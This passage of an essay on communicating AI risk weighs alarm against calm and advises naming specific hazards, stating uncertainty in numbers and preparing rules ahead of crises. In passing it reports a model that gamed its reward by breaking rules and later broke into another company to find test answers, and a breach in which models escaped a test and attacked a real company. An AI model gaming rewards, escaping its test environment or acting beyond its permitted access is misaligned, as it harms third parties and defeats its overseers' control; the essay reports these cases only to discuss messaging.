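Industry groups and many researchers object that alarm produces rules aimed at the wrong target. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for action on actual risks. The court order against Golden Rice and the pollution from the coal that replaced German reactors support this objection. In AI, a ban on open models would have hampered Hugging Face's own defence.

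Calm also does great harm when the hazard is real, as it did with leaded petrol and British beef. Companies that now call for calm about AI would save money under weaker rules, as the makers of leaded petrol did. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind their reassurance.

In reply to the editorial, *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that people can care about both present and future risks, and the results from Hoes and Gilardi suggest that readers do. The history supports a narrower complaint than one against alarm in general, because the worst rules came from fear of a whole technology, with little attention to which part of it did harm. Speakers can reduce the danger of such rules by naming a specific hazard and a specific remedy.

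### Advice for people who speak about AI risk

Pairing a message about AI risk with a specific rule has the best support. Health messages worked about twice as well when they included something people could do. In the focus groups, people supported particular rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". The rule should also address the failure in question, which an off switch did not do after the Hugging Face breach. There is weaker evidence that such messages lead people to act, since few of the people who promised to sign a petition did so.

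A warning about AI is clearer when it names the hazard and explains the mechanism. "AI could go rogue" gives a listener nothing to picture or check. A clearer warning would explain that a company rewarded a model for completing tasks, that the model sometimes got its reward by breaking rules, and that it later broke into another company to find the answers to a test. The evidence for this approach is moderate at best. A concrete story did better than warnings from famous people in the focus groups, and concrete themes did better in the message ranking, but neither study isolated the effect of explaining a mechanism.

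*Speakers should state the uncertainty, in numbers where possible.* Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people in 2020, and found that giving a numerical range with a statistic reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague phrases about uncertainty reduced trust more. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, for which a range is easy to calculate. Estimates of extinction rest on judgement and vary widely between experts, so a speaker should also explain who made the estimate and how much others disagree, though nobody has tested how audiences react to that.

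Campaigners should say what an incident does and does not show. The Hugging Face breach shows that models can escape a test and attack a real company, but not that they wanted to hurt anyone, that ChatGPT would do the same to its users, or that a later model will be impossible to stop. The argument for this restraint comes mostly from Slovic's finding about trust, since one exposed exaggeration could lose a campaigner more trust than several accurate statements would gain. Admitting the limits of an incident may make a warning less persuasive, but no experiment has measured whether it does.

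Before it knows what will go wrong, a campaign can draft a rule, write a short explanation and have people ready to speak to reporters. The evidence for preparing this way comes from case histories such as the 1938 drug law, Superfund and the British offences that followed the Grok scandal. These are famous successes, and there is no count of the drafts that were prepared but never had a crisis to help them pass. Preparing takes few resources, so even moderate evidence is enough to justify it.

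A speaker who says an AI disaster is likely this year risks losing credibility if none happens. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker's estimate is right or that the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year. If the speaker puts the chance for this year at 90% and nothing happens, the listener should now think the speaker only 9% likely to be right (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.99)). If the speaker had said 5%, that figure would have fallen only from 50% to 49%. Evidence on how real audiences respond to false alarms is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false, but some later surveys of residents found no such effect.
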